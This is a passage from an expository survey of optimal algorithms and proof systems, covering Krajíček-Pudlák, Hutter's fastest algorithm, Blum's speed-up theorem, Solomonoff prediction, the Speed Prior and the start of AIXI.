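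Cook and Jan Krajíček showed in 2007 that an optimal system exists if the checker receives just one extra bit for each proof length. Nobody has to know how to compute these bits. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, 2026) describes the construction. A proof in the combined system contains an $f$-proof of length $n$, for some program $f$, padded so that the total length encodes both $f$ and $n$. The bit for that total length is 1 if $f$ outputs only tautologies on strings of length $n$, and the checker accepts the $f$-proof only if the bit is 1.

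### The theorem of Krajíček and Pudlák

Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), in *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories*, proved that a p-optimal proof system for TAUT exists exactly when an optimal algorithm for TAUT exists. Here an algorithm $M$ that decides TAUT is optimal if, for every other algorithm $M'$ that decides TAUT, there is a polynomial $p$ with

$$T_M(\varphi) \le p\big(|\varphi|,\, T_{M'}(\varphi)\big)$$

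for every tautology $\varphi$, where $|\varphi|$ is the length of the formula and $T$ is running time. This is a looser standard than Levin's constant factor. If $M'$ takes a million steps, $M$ may square that and take a trillion. The condition also places no limit on the time $M$ takes to reject a formula that is not a tautology. Jochen Messner later named such algorithms optimal acceptors.

One direction of the proof assumes that a p-optimal proof system $P$ exists. Given a formula $\varphi$, an algorithm can use universal search to look for a $P$-proof of $\varphi$ and accept as soon as it finds one.

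To see that this is optimal, let $B$ be any correct algorithm for TAUT. A complete record of $B$ accepting $\varphi$ serves as a proof of $\varphi$, because a checker can replay it step by step. These records form a proof system, which is sound because $B$ is correct. Since $P$ is p-optimal, some polynomial-time program $T$ translates the records into $P$-proofs. Running $B$ and then $T$ finds a $P$-proof in time polynomial in $B$'s running time and the length of $\varphi$. This combination is one of the programs in the search, so the search takes at most a constant factor longer. An exhaustive check running in parallel rejects the formulas that are not tautologies.

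In the other direction, suppose $M$ is an optimal algorithm for TAUT. The new proof system has to accept proofs from any sound system $Q$, so it must check that $Q$ is sound. It can use $M$ to check this for one proof length at a time.

1. Let $S_{Q,n}$ be a propositional formula expressing that every $Q$-proof of length $n$ proves a tautology. Its size is polynomial in $n$, and it is a tautology exactly when $Q$ is sound at that length.

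2. A proof of $\varphi$ in the new system consists of the program for $Q$, a $Q$-proof $w$ of $\varphi$, and a record of $M$ accepting $S_{Q,|w|}$. The checker replays everything. Since $M$ is correct, $Q$ is sound at length $|w|$, so $\varphi$ is a tautology.

3. The record must not be too long. If $Q$ is sound, then $S_{Q,1}, S_{Q,2}, \dots$ are all tautologies of an easily recognisable form. A correct algorithm made especially for $Q$ can accept formulas of this form on sight and use a slower method for the rest. Since $M$ is at most polynomially slower than that algorithm, it accepts $S_{Q,n}$ in time polynomial in $n$.

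Anyone with a $Q$-proof can therefore construct a proof in the new system in polynomial time, so the new system is p-optimal. Step 3 uses the lemma in *On Optimal Inverters* that an optimal acceptor is fast on every easily recognisable subset of its "yes" instances.

Krajíček and Pudlák relate optimal proof systems to statements of the form "theory $S$ has no proof of a contradiction of length at most $n$". Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove these bounded versions, with proofs of length polynomial in $n$. Krajíček and Pudlák show that an optimal proof system for TAUT exists exactly when a single true, finitely axiomatised theory has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded statements for every consistent, finitely axiomatised theory $S$. They conjecture that no such theory exists. If one did, and the polynomial were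 small, mathematicians could carry out a finite version of David Hilbert's programme of proving mathematics consistent by elementary means.

Later work extended the equivalence between p-optimal systems and optimal acceptors. Zenon Sadowski proved it for satisfiable formulas in 1999. Messner proved it for every set with a padding function, which lengthens an instance without changing its answer. It is not known whether the equivalence holds without padding. Chen and Flum also show, in *On p-Optimal Proof Systems and Logics for PTIME*, that TAUT has a p-optimal system if and only if a certain logic expresses exactly the polynomial-time properties of finite structures, such as networks.

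*Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) shows that, for any fixed proof system, universal search finds proofs at most polynomially more slowly than any other algorithm. It also shows that an algorithm that is optimal across all proof systems exists exactly when a p-optimal proof system does. The remaining difficulty is therefore choosing which proof system to search in, which universal search doesn't resolve.

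### Whether an optimal algorithm exists

Some problems provably have no optimal acceptor. *On Optimal Inverters* presents an example by Larry Stockmeyer, a set $Q_0$ of program codes. A program's code belongs to $Q_0$ if the program doesn't accept its own code, or accepts it only after more than $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the code.

Let $B$ be any program that accepts exactly the members of $Q_0$. If $B$'s code were not in $Q_0$, $B$ would not accept it, which would put it in $Q_0$. So the code is in $Q_0$, and $B$ accepts it only after more than $2^n$ steps. Adding useless instructions to $B$ produces infinitely many longer codes on which $B$ is just as slow for their length. A better program recognises these padded codes and accepts them immediately. The same construction then improves that program, and so on without end. So no problem that is at least as hard as every problem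 solvable in exponential time has an optimal acceptor.

This argument doesn't apply to TAUT, which is probably easier than those problems. Most researchers still believe that TAUT has no optimal algorithm and no optimal proof system, as Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured. But Egidy and Glaßer (2024), in *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find*, note that no widely believed assumption about complexity classes, such as NP ≠ coNP, is known to settle the question.

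Optimal systems would exist under assumptions that most researchers reject. The simplest is P = NP, since TAUT would then have a polynomial-time algorithm. Johannes Köbler, Messner and Jacobo Torán proved that weaker assumptions are enough. TAUT has a p-optimal system if EE = NEE, and an optimal one if NEE = coNEE, where EE is the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, $2^{O(2^n)}$, and NEE is the same class for programs that may guess. Since P = NP implies EE = NEE, a proof that TAUT has no p-optimal system would also prove P ≠ NP.

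UP is the class of NP problems whose "yes" instances have exactly one certificate. A p-optimal system for TAUT would imply, among other things, that UP contains a hardest problem, to which all the others in UP reduce. Nobody has found such a problem, which is a weak reason to doubt that a p-optimal system for TAUT exists.

Two recent results explain why the question is hard to settle in either direction. An oracle is a hypothetical database that every program can query in a single step, and many standard proofs in complexity theory stay valid whichever oracle the programs have. Egidy and Glaßer constructed an oracle relative to which no problem in PSPACE (solvable with polynomial memory) but outside NP has an optimal proof system. In February 2026, Egidy constructed another, relative to which every problem in PSPACE has a p-optimal one. The polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that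 starts with P and NP, is infinite relative to both oracles. Methods that work for all oracles therefore can't settle the question for TAUT, even if researchers assume that the hierarchy is infinite, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Another approach is to look for a jump operator, which turns any proof system into one that the original system can't simulate. If a program computes such an operator for TAUT, then TAUT has no optimal system. Erfan Khaniki asked in 2024 whether the converse is true. Egidy (2026), in *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems*, constructs an oracle relative to which TAUT has neither an optimal system nor a computable jump operator. Proving the converse would therefore also require methods that fail for some oracles. But Egidy shows that a computable jump operator exists for essentially all sets already known to have no optimal system.

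### Optimal algorithms that may err

An optimal algorithm does exist if it may make a few mistakes. Hirsch and Itsykson gave the first construction in 2009, and *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with applications to proof complexity* (Hirsch, Itsykson and colleagues, 2010) simplified it. The result needs no unproved assumption. The construction deals with unsound programs by testing each program on inputs that the program should not accept.

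The task is to recognise unsatisfiable formulas, and a mistake is accepting a satisfiable one. The user chooses a sampler, a program that quickly generates random satisfiable formulas, for example by picking a hidden assignment and then drawing random clauses that this assignment satisfies. The user also chooses a number $d$, and the algorithm must accept a formula from the sampler with probability less than $1/d$. For an input of length $n$, the algorithm works as follows.

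1. It runs the first $n/2$ programs on a standard list side by side, along with an exhaustive check.

2. When a program accepts the input after $T$ steps, the algorithm draws $2n^3d^3$ formulas from the sampler and runs the program on each for up to $T$ steps.

3. If the program accepts at most a fraction $1/(2dn)$ of these formulas, the algorithm accepts the input. Otherwise it discards the program and continues with the others.

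A program that passes this test can still be wrong, but it adds less than $2/(dn)$ to the probability of a mistake. With $n/2$ programs, the total stays below $1/d$.

Any correct program is on the list, so the algorithm includes it for all sufficiently long inputs. A correct program never accepts a satisfiable formula, so it always passes the test. The algorithm is therefore at most polynomially slower than any correct program on unsatisfiable formulas, where the polynomial also depends on $n$ and $d$. The same bound holds relative to programs that make a few mistakes.

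The polynomial is large. For $n = 100$ and $d = 10$, the algorithm runs 50 programs and draws two billion test formulas each time one of them accepts. The error bound applies only to formulas from the chosen sampler. If a satisfiable formula comes from another source, such as a chip designer's verification software, the algorithm may wrongly accept it on every run.

If every coNP problem had a polynomial-time algorithm of this error-prone kind for every sampler, the existence of an optimal one would be unremarkable. Hirsch and colleagues also show that some problem and sampler have no such polynomial-time algorithm exactly when there is a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs, at least for infinitely many input lengths. Cryptographers assume that such functions exist.

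For proof systems that may err, the construction yields a system that is optimal among those whose proofs an algorithm can find efficiently, possibly after translating them into another system. It is still open whether there is an optimal one among all proof systems that may err.

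## Hutter's fastest algorithm for well-defined problems

Universal search has to test every answer, and it can be about $2^l$ times slower than a solver of length $l$. In 2000 Hutter, then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, found a way to avoid both problems. If a program comes with a mathematical proof that it is always correct, its answers need no testing. His algorithm, Hutter search, looks for such proofs while it works on the problem. On large enough inputs it takes only about five times as long as the fastest program with a suitable proof.

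A short first version of the paper, *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, already had the factor of 5. On his web page for the full 2002 paper, Hutter quotes a reviewer who called the result excellent and unexpected.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hutter search applies to any well-defined problem, meaning one with a formal specification. The specification is typically a program $p^*$ that is correct but slow. For multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, $p^*$ could be the school method, which takes $n^2(2n-1)$ additions and multiplications. Hutter search computes the same function as $p^*$, and Theorem 1 bounds its running time on input $x$ by

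$$T_H(x) \le 5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p.$$

This holds for every program $p$ that can be proved to give the same output as $p^*$ and to take at most $t_p(x)$ steps on every input $x$.

The time bound $t_p$ is a small program that reads $x$ and prints a number of steps. The middle term contains $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$, the time this calculation takes, which is usually tiny. For example, Volker Strassen's matrix multiplication algorithm of 1969 takes at most $c \cdot n^{2.81}$ steps for some constant $c$, and a computer can compute this bound in about $\log^2 n$ steps. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on $p$ but not on $x$.

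The user doesn't need to know $p$, its time bound or the proofs. It is enough that they exist.

Hutter considers the conditions mild for well-specified problems. People who invent an algorithm for satisfiability or for the digits of $\pi$ usually prove that it works, and often prove a time bound too. Some programs, such as certain solvers for the travelling salesman problem, have a proof of correctness but no good time bound that is quick to compute. One can then use the program's running time as $t_p$, by running $p$ and counting the steps. But computing this bound takes as long as solving the problem, so the guarantee weakens to a factor of $5 + d_p$, which is enormous. The theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

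### Three processes

Hutter search gives most of its time to one proven program and uses the rest to look for a better one, because running all the proven programs side by side would bring back the factor $2^l$. It runs three processes in parallel.

1. Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs in some formal system. If the last line of a proof states that a program $p$ always agrees with $p^*$ and never takes more than $t_p(x)$ steps, A adds the pair $(p, t_p)$ to a list.

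2. Process B gets another 10% and computes $t_p(x)$ for the pairs on the list. It runs these calculations side by side, giving each a share $2^{-l(p)-l(t_p)}$ of its time, and records the program with the smallest bound so far.

3. Process C gets the remaining 80% and runs programs for periods of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... steps. At the start of each period, it takes the program with the smallest bound (or $p^*$ if there is none yet) and runs it from the beginning. When a program finishes, C prints the output and stops all three processes.

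Process B is necessary because the best program can depend on the input. Suppose one program for multiplying matrices has the bound $2n^3$ and another has $100n^{2.5}$. The first bound is smaller for $n = 1{,}000$ (two billion steps versus about three billion), but the second is smaller for $n = 10{,}000$ (one trillion versus two trillion).

An example with unrealistically small numbers shows how C works. Suppose $p^*$ needs 10,000 steps on $x$. After 500 steps in total, A and B have found a program $q$ with a time bound of 1,000 steps, though $q$ actually needs 900. By then, C has run $p^*$ for eight full periods and is partway through the period of 256 steps. It finishes that period, then runs $q$ for 512 steps, which isn't enough. In the next period, of 1,024 steps, it starts $q$ again and gets the answer after 900. C has now taken 1,923 steps. Since C gets 80% of the time, the total is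 about 2,400 steps, which is more than twice what $q$ needs but about a quarter of what $p^*$ needs.

Process B is a version of universal search and has the usual exponential slowdown, but only in calculating time bounds, which is quick, and not in solving the problem. Process A also takes exponential time, but that time doesn't depend on $x$.

### Where the factor of 5 comes from

Let $p$ be the program to compare with, and let $l$ be the length in bits of the shortest proof that puts $(p, t_p)$ on the list.

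1. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ candidate proofs of length up to $l$. Checking one takes $O(l^2)$ steps, since for each line the checker may have to look back through the whole proof. With a tenth of the time, A finds the proof by time $T_A = 10 \cdot 2^{l+1} \cdot O(l^2)$.

2. B then has to compute $t_p(x)$, which it finishes by time $T_B = T_A + 10 \cdot 2^{l(p)+l(t_p)} \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$.

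3. From then on, the smallest known bound is at most $t_p(x)$. Suppose C is in a period of length $k_0$ at time $T_B$, so $k_0$ is at most about $0.8\,T_B$. If the next period is long enough for the best program, C stops before the end of it. It has then taken fewer than $4k_0$ steps, so the total time is at most $4T_B$.

4. Otherwise C continues until the first period that is longer than the smallest bound. That period has at most $2t_p(x)$ steps, and together with all earlier periods at most $4t_p(x)$. Since C gets 80% of the time, the total time is at most $4t_p(x)/0.8 = 5t_p(x)$.

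The running time is therefore at most $5t_p(x) + 4T_B$. Multiplying out $4T_B$ gives the two constants:

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{l(p)+l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{l+1} \cdot O(l^2).$$

The calculation assumes that the machine can simulate programs and switch between them without losing time. On a machine that can't run processes in parallel, A and B take up to four times as long.

The factor of 5 is the 4 from the doubling periods divided by C's 80% share of the time. Giving C almost all the time reduces the factor to $4 + \varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$, while $c_p$ and $d_p$ grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Hutter wrote that he could not reduce the factor further, but Schmidhuber reports that it can go below $1 + \varepsilon$, citing a 2002 personal communication from Hutter.

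A simpler process C is enough to confirm this. It runs its current program without restarts and switches only if another program's bound is smaller than the time the current one may still need. At time $T_B$, program $p$ is available, so C needs at most $t_p(x)$ further steps, and later switches can only reduce that number. If C gets 99% of the time and A and B get half a percent each, the factor is about 1.01, but the constants are about five times as large.

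### How large the constants are

Take a proof of 1,000 bits, and set the hidden constant in $O(l^2)$ to 1. Then

$$c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{1001} \cdot 1000^2 \approx 10^{309}.$$

A computer that had performed a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about $4 \cdot 10^{26}$ steps. 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of plain text, too short for nearly any formal proof that a useful program is correct and fast. Each additional bit more than doubles $c_p$.

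The other constant, $d_p$, is smaller but still far too large for practical use. For a 100-bit program with a 50-bit time bound, $d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{150}$, or about $6 \cdot 10^{46}$. If the bound takes 1,000 steps to compute, the middle term adds about $6 \cdot 10^{49}$ steps.

The $c_p$ term applies only once across inputs, because process A doesn't depend on $x$. It can save its list and continue from the same place when the next input arrives. The middle term recurs with each input.

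### A variant with no additive constant

In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, Chedid (2017) claims to avoid the additive constant. The algorithm works in rounds with a budget of $t = 2, 4, 8, \dots$ steps. In each round it goes through the proofs $f$ of length up to $\log_2 t$ and writes down the first $t \cdot 2^{-l(f)}$ characters of each. When this yields a pair $(p, t_p)$, it spends up to $t \cdot 2^{-l(p)-l(t_p)}$ steps computing the bound. It then runs the program with the smallest bound for up to $t$ steps. Chedid's stated running time is $O(l(f)^2) \cdot t_p(x)$, where $f$ is the proof for the winning program. With a 1,000-bit proof and a hidden constant of 1, the running time would be a million times $t_p(x)$.

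The derivation wrongly assumes that the search stops with a budget no larger than $t_p(x)$. The budget must also be large enough to find the proof and to compute the time bound. In Hutter's theorem, $c_p$ and $d_p$ account for this additional time. For an input that the winning program solves in 1,000 steps, the derivation gives a search time of about a billion steps, but the algorithm doesn't consider 1,000-bit proofs until the budget reaches $2^{1000}$, about $10^{301}$ steps.

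Another step fails even for very large inputs. To add up the time spent checking all the proofs in a round, Chedid replaces the length of each proof with the length of the winning one. But a round includes proofs of length up to $\log_2 t$, which grows with the budget $t$. When the budget reaches $2^{2000}$, the longest proofs have 2,000 bits, so $l(f)^2$ is four million for them, compared with one million for the winning proof.

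It is possible to repair the algorithm. Suppose the proofs come from a prefix-free code, and each gets a share $2^{-l(f)}$ of the round's budget that has to cover checking as well. By the Kraft inequality, a round then spends at most $t$ steps on proofs. It spends at most $t$ on time bounds, if it tries each pair once, and another $t$ on running the best program. Adding up the rounds gives a total of at most 12 times the largest of

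$$t_p(x), \qquad 2^{l(f)} \cdot O(l(f)^2), \qquad 2^{l(p)+l(t_p)} \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x).$$

This is Hutter's bound with somewhat different numbers. Chedid's variant is simpler to describe than Hutter's three parallel processes, but it still has the additive constant.

### Matrix multiplication

Hutter's main example is matrix multiplication. Universal search is poorly suited to it because Hutter knew of no way to check a product that was faster than computing it with Strassen's algorithm. Hutter search avoids this problem because it doesn't check products.

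Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster test that carries a small risk of error. It checks whether $AB = C$ by choosing a random vector $v$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. This takes about $n^2$ steps and exposes a wrong $C$ with probability at least one half, so 20 repetitions miss it less than once in a million times. Universal search could use this test, repeating it more times as it examines more candidates, but the factor $2^l$ would remain. Randomness seems to be essential here. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) reports that checking a product of real matrices without randomness has the same exponent as computing it.

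The exponent of matrix multiplication, $\omega$, is the smallest number such that, for every $\gamma > 0$, two $n \times n$ matrices can be multiplied in $O(n^{\omega+\gamma})$ arithmetic operations. Strassen's algorithm shows that $\omega < 2.81$. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, recounts the slow progress since then. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the bound to 2.3755 in 1990, and the best published bound from more than three decades of refining their method is 2.371177.

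In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that $\omega \le 9/4 = 2.25$. Outside researchers have since worked through the argument, and Li gives a streamlined proof. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bound holds over every field, not only the complex numbers. OpenAI's proof did not construct an algorithm. Pass (2026) constructs one for integer matrices in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, though he describes the constants as enormous.

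Given the school method as $p^*$, Hutter search has always been able to multiply integer matrices in $O(n^{9/4+\gamma})$ operations for any $\gamma > 0$. This is because the theorem applies to every program that has the required proofs, including those that nobody had discovered in 2002. But this growth rate only appears for very large matrices. With $c_p = 10^{309}$, the term $5n^{9/4}$ is smaller than the additive constant until the matrices have about $10^{137}$ rows, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

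Hutter pointed out that nobody knew whether an algorithm exists that multiplies matrices in about $n^2 \log n$ steps, but that if one does and has the required proofs, Hutter search is already nearly as fast. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page OpenAI preprint of 24 November 2026 claiming that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which would rule out such an algorithm. According to the Russian news article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the preprint states that any arithmetic method needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. The machine-checked part of the proof covers only methods without division, and nobody had announced an independent check when the article appeared. For now, the upper bound is much better supported than the lower bound.

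### Blum's speed-up theorem

Blum's speed-up theorem seems to rule out a theorem like Hutter's, because it shows that some problems have no fastest program. It says that for some computable functions $f$, for every program that computes $f(n)$ in $T(n)$ steps, another takes fewer than $\log T(n)$ steps on all but finitely many inputs. The theorem also holds for speed-ups much larger than a logarithm.

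The proof constructs such a function $f$. We number all programs 0, 1, 2, ... and choose a function $h$ that grows so fast that $h(m)$ is far larger than $2^{h(m-1)}$. To define $f(n)$, we look among programs 0 to $n$ for the first program $i$ that is not yet crossed off and finishes on input $n$ within $h(n-i)$ steps. If there is one, we give $f(n)$ a value different from that program's output and cross the program off. Otherwise, we set $f(n) = 0$.

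A program that gets crossed off is wrong on some input. So if program $i$ computes $f$, it never gets crossed off and therefore takes more than $h(n-i)$ steps on all but finitely many inputs.

But there is always a faster way to compute $f$. For any number $k$, programs numbered below $k$ are crossed off on only finitely many inputs. A new program can use a table to store what happens up to the last of those inputs. On larger inputs, it can ignore the programs below $k$ and simulate only the rest, which takes roughly $h(n-k)$ steps. If $k$ is sufficiently larger than $i$, this is less than the logarithm of the number of steps program $i$ needs. The new program also has a number, so the same argument produces a still faster one, and so on forever.

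The tables generally get longer as $k$ increases. No general method can compute them, because that would require knowing which programs will never be crossed off. As Hutter puts it, a sequence of ever faster and longer programs exists, but it is incomputable.

When Hutter search starts with any program for $f$, it also computes $f$. By Blum's theorem, some program $q$ for $f$ therefore takes only the logarithm of Hutter search's time on large inputs. If the formal system could prove $q$ correct, Theorem 1, with the running time of $q$ as the time bound, would guarantee that Hutter search takes at most $5 + d_q$ times as long as $q$, plus a constant. But the exponential gap between their running times eventually exceeds any such bound. So $q$ is correct, but the system cannot prove it.

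Hutter search avoids the speed-up theorem by ignoring programs without a proof of correctness. For problems like Blum's, there are therefore correct programs faster than Hutter search by as wide a margin as one likes.

### The fastest program is also among the shortest

In Blum's construction, faster programs need longer tables. Hutter shows that there is no such trade-off among provably correct programs. He defines $K''(p^*)$ as the length of the shortest program that is provably equivalent to $p^*$. Because the equivalence must be provable, an algorithm can approximate this length from above by listing proofs and keeping the shortest program found so far. Without this requirement, no algorithm converges to the right value.

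By Theorem 2, there is a program equivalent to $p^*$ whose length is at most $K''(p^*) + O(1)$ and whose running time satisfies the bound in Theorem 1. The proof uses the shortest program provably equivalent to $p^*$ as the specification for Hutter search. The rest of Hutter search is the same for every problem, so it adds only a fixed number of bits.

Suppose a program for the school method of multiplying matrices is 500 bits long and one for a much faster method is 100,000 bits long. Hutter search with the 500-bit specification has the same growth rate as the fast method but doesn't store the fast method's code. It rediscovers the method while it runs, and $c_p$ includes the time this takes. Hutter concludes that longer programs can't improve the order of growth and can save at most a finite number of steps, though that number may be $10^{309}$.

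Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that although Hutter search is equivalent to $p^*$, the formal system it uses cannot prove this. Hutter search relies on every equivalence that the system proves. If the system were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that a program printing only zeros multiplies matrices. A proof that Hutter search is always correct would therefore also prove that the system is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

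Hutter's argument that the algorithm works is thus a proof about the formal system, made from outside it. For the same reason, Hutter search never appears on its own list of proven programs. The short, fast program of Theorem 2 is not one of the provably equivalent programs that define $K''$, even though it is nearly as short as the shortest of them. Anyone who trusts the system's proofs can still trust the algorithm, but the reason for trusting those proofs has to come from outside the system.

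### Hutter's doubts about practical use

Hutter admits that his bounds for the constants are "tremendous" and seem to rule out a direct implementation. He hopes that his algorithm, like universal search, will do better in practice than its constants suggest. But universal search succeeds quickly when some solver is short, whereas Hutter search also needs a short proof.

His first suggestion is to replace the enumeration of all proofs with a good theorem prover, possibly for a restricted class of problems. In the 1,000-bit example, the number of candidate proofs contributes a factor of about $10^{301}$ to the running time, and a prover that skips most of them could greatly reduce it. The worst-case guarantee would then depend on how well the prover finds the relevant proofs.

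Hutter's second suggestion, which he calls more speculative, is to use holographic proofs, which are written in a special format that lets a checker verify them by reading only a small part. He writes that they might reduce $c_p$ and $d_p$ to their logarithms. Faster checking alone seems unlikely to do this. In the example, checking a proof accounts for a factor of $1000^2$. Even if checking took a single step, $c_p$ would still be about $10^{303}$, because the search would have to go through just as many candidates.

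Schmidhuber writes that both universal search and Hutter search may be "academic exercises" because of their large constants. Hutter ends by asking whether searching for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. Universal search, fast matrix multiplication and his own algorithm all suggest that it does, though he adds that this may only reflect "our inability to do better". Pass's algorithm for multiplying matrices, which has enormous constants, is another example.

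## Prediction and action within a time limit

Universal search and Hutter search work on problems that stay the same during the search. If a candidate program fails, the solver has lost only time and can try another. An agent, such as a robot or a trading program, changes its surroundings with each action, so it can't test a way of behaving over its whole future and then go back to the beginning.

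*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an extreme example. An agent starts by pressing one of two buttons, with no way to tell them apart beforehand. One leads to "heaven", where it gets a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and the other leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0. A solver could try both buttons and keep the better result, but the agent gets only one attempt. An agent built for the world it is in gets the maximum reward, but no single agent can come close to that in both possible worlds. So a guarantee like the one for universal search can't hold for agents in general.

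Robots face a less artificial version of this problem. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stop for good before it has learned anything about recharging. Hutter concludes that such a robot needs to start with some built-in abilities, much as animals have reflexes.

Even when no mistake is fatal, searching for what has worked is different from predicting what will work. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) illustrates this with two boxes. In trial $n$, the left box contains $100n$ Swiss francs and the right box $2^n$, and the agent may open only one. It doesn't know the rule. Over the first nine trials, the left box yields 4,500 francs in total and the right box 1,022, so a good searcher settles on "open the left box". In trial 10, however, the right box contains 1,024 francs and the left one 1,000. By trial 20, the right box contains over a million francs and the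 left one 2,000. A good agent should predict this and switch in trial 10.

To predict this, the agent needs evidence, which costs money. Opening the right box in the first three trials reveals 2, 4 and 8 francs but earns 586 francs less than opening the left box. Those three numbers fit $2^n$, but they also fit $n^2 - n + 2$, under which the right box doesn't overtake the left one until trial 101, so the agent needs a way to weigh the two rules against each other.

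### Solomonoff's prediction by weighted programs

Solomonoff's method of prediction, which favours short programs, provides a way to do this. If $x$ is the string of bits observed so far, its prior probability is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x\dots} 2^{-l(p)},$$

where the sum is over all programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$. This is the chance that a universal machine prints $x$ first when coin tosses supply its program. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

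Suppose the data consist of "01" repeated 500 times. A 10-bit program might print "01" forever, while a 30-bit program prints it 500 times and then only ones. Both fit the data so far, but the first has $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the weight of the second, so the next bit is almost certainly 0. If it is 1 instead, the first program no longer fits the data and is discarded.

Hutter proved a limit on how much this method loses by not knowing the source of the data. Let $\mu$ be the true probability distribution, $K(\mu)$ the length of its shortest program and $L_\mu$ the expected number of mistakes of a predictor that knows $\mu$. Solomonoff's predictor then makes at most

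$$2 \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L_\mu \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}$$

more mistakes on average. If a 100-bit program generates the data without any randomness, then $L_\mu = 0$ and the predictor makes at most 138 mistakes, however long the sequence. If the data are so noisy that even someone who knows $\mu$ makes 10,000 mistakes, the predictor makes at most about 1,800 more.

No program can compute $M$, because no method determines which of the slower programs will eventually print the next bit. But the bound also holds for smaller collections of predictors. Schmidhuber suggests averaging the forecasts of 1,000 commercial stock-market programs. With equal weights, $\ln 1000$ replaces $\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ in the formula. If one of the programs is always right, the average makes at most 13 mistakes in total.

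### The Speed Prior

$M$ gives a short program the same weight whether it takes a second or a trillion years. In 2002 Schmidhuber proposed a prior that takes account of time. He assumes that some machine with limited resources computes the data, and postulates that all data needing more than $t$ steps have a total probability at most proportional to $1/t$. The result is the Speed Prior,

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-l(p)},$$

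where $p \to_i x$ means that program $p$ prints $x$ in phase $i$ of universal search. Since phase $i$ allows $p$ only $2^{i-l(p)}$ steps, data that universal search reaches early get a high probability.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor,

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} \frac{2^{-2l(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the time $p$ takes to print $x$. The length counts twice because the phase number already includes it. They also introduce a variant, $S_{Kt}$, that has $2^{-l(p)}$ in place of $2^{-2l(p)}$ and so penalises exactly the sum $l + \log_2 t$ that defines Levin complexity.

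Suppose a 10-bit program that takes $2^{30}$ steps and a 20-bit program that takes $2^{10}$ steps have produced the same output so far. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program 1,024 times as much weight as the faster one, and the variant does the reverse. Schmidhuber's prior gives the two equal weight.

Filan and colleagues proved the first results on how well these priors predict and how long they take to compute:

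| | Speed Prior | Variant $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in $n$ predictions, data from a polynomial-time program | order of $\log n$ | order of $\log n$ |
| Extra loss on random data from a quickly computable distribution | no useful bound known | at most order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$ |
| Computing time, any data | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Computing time, data from a polynomial-time program | polynomial | exponential |

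If a 50-bit program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $n^2$ steps, a predictor based on the Speed Prior makes fewer than 200 mistakes in the first million predictions.

Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time for all data, even approximately. If one could, a polynomial-time program could generate a sequence by always choosing the next bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor should make only about $\log n$ mistakes on any sequence that a polynomial-time program generates, but it would get every bit of this one wrong. By the same argument, any method that learns to predict all polynomial-time sequences this well must take more than polynomial time on some data.

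The Speed Prior is therefore fast on the deterministic sequences it provably predicts, while the variant handles randomness but is far too slow. Filan and colleagues suspect that the stronger result for random data does not hold for the Speed Prior. This would trouble Schmidhuber less, because he thinks apparent randomness in physics is the output of some fast program we haven't discovered yet. He also predicts from the Speed Prior that large-scale quantum computers won't work well.

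### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, applies Solomonoff's idea to an agent. In each cycle $i$, the agent takes an action $a_i$ and receives a percept $e_i$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_i$. In cycle $k$, AIXI chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q:\, q(a_1 \dots a_m) = e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-l(q)}.$$

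The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program of length $l(q)$ that takes the agent's actions and returns percepts, so it could be the environment. The last sum adds up the weights of the programs that reproduce everything up to cycle $k-1$ and then respond to the planned actions with the percepts $e_k, \dots, e_m$. This sum is multiplied by the total reward from now until cycle $m$, the last one the agent cares about. Each $\sum_{e_i}$ sums over the possible percepts in cycle $i$, and each $\max_{a_i}$ picks the best action given what the agent will have observed by then. The $\arg\max$ returns the best action for the current cycle.

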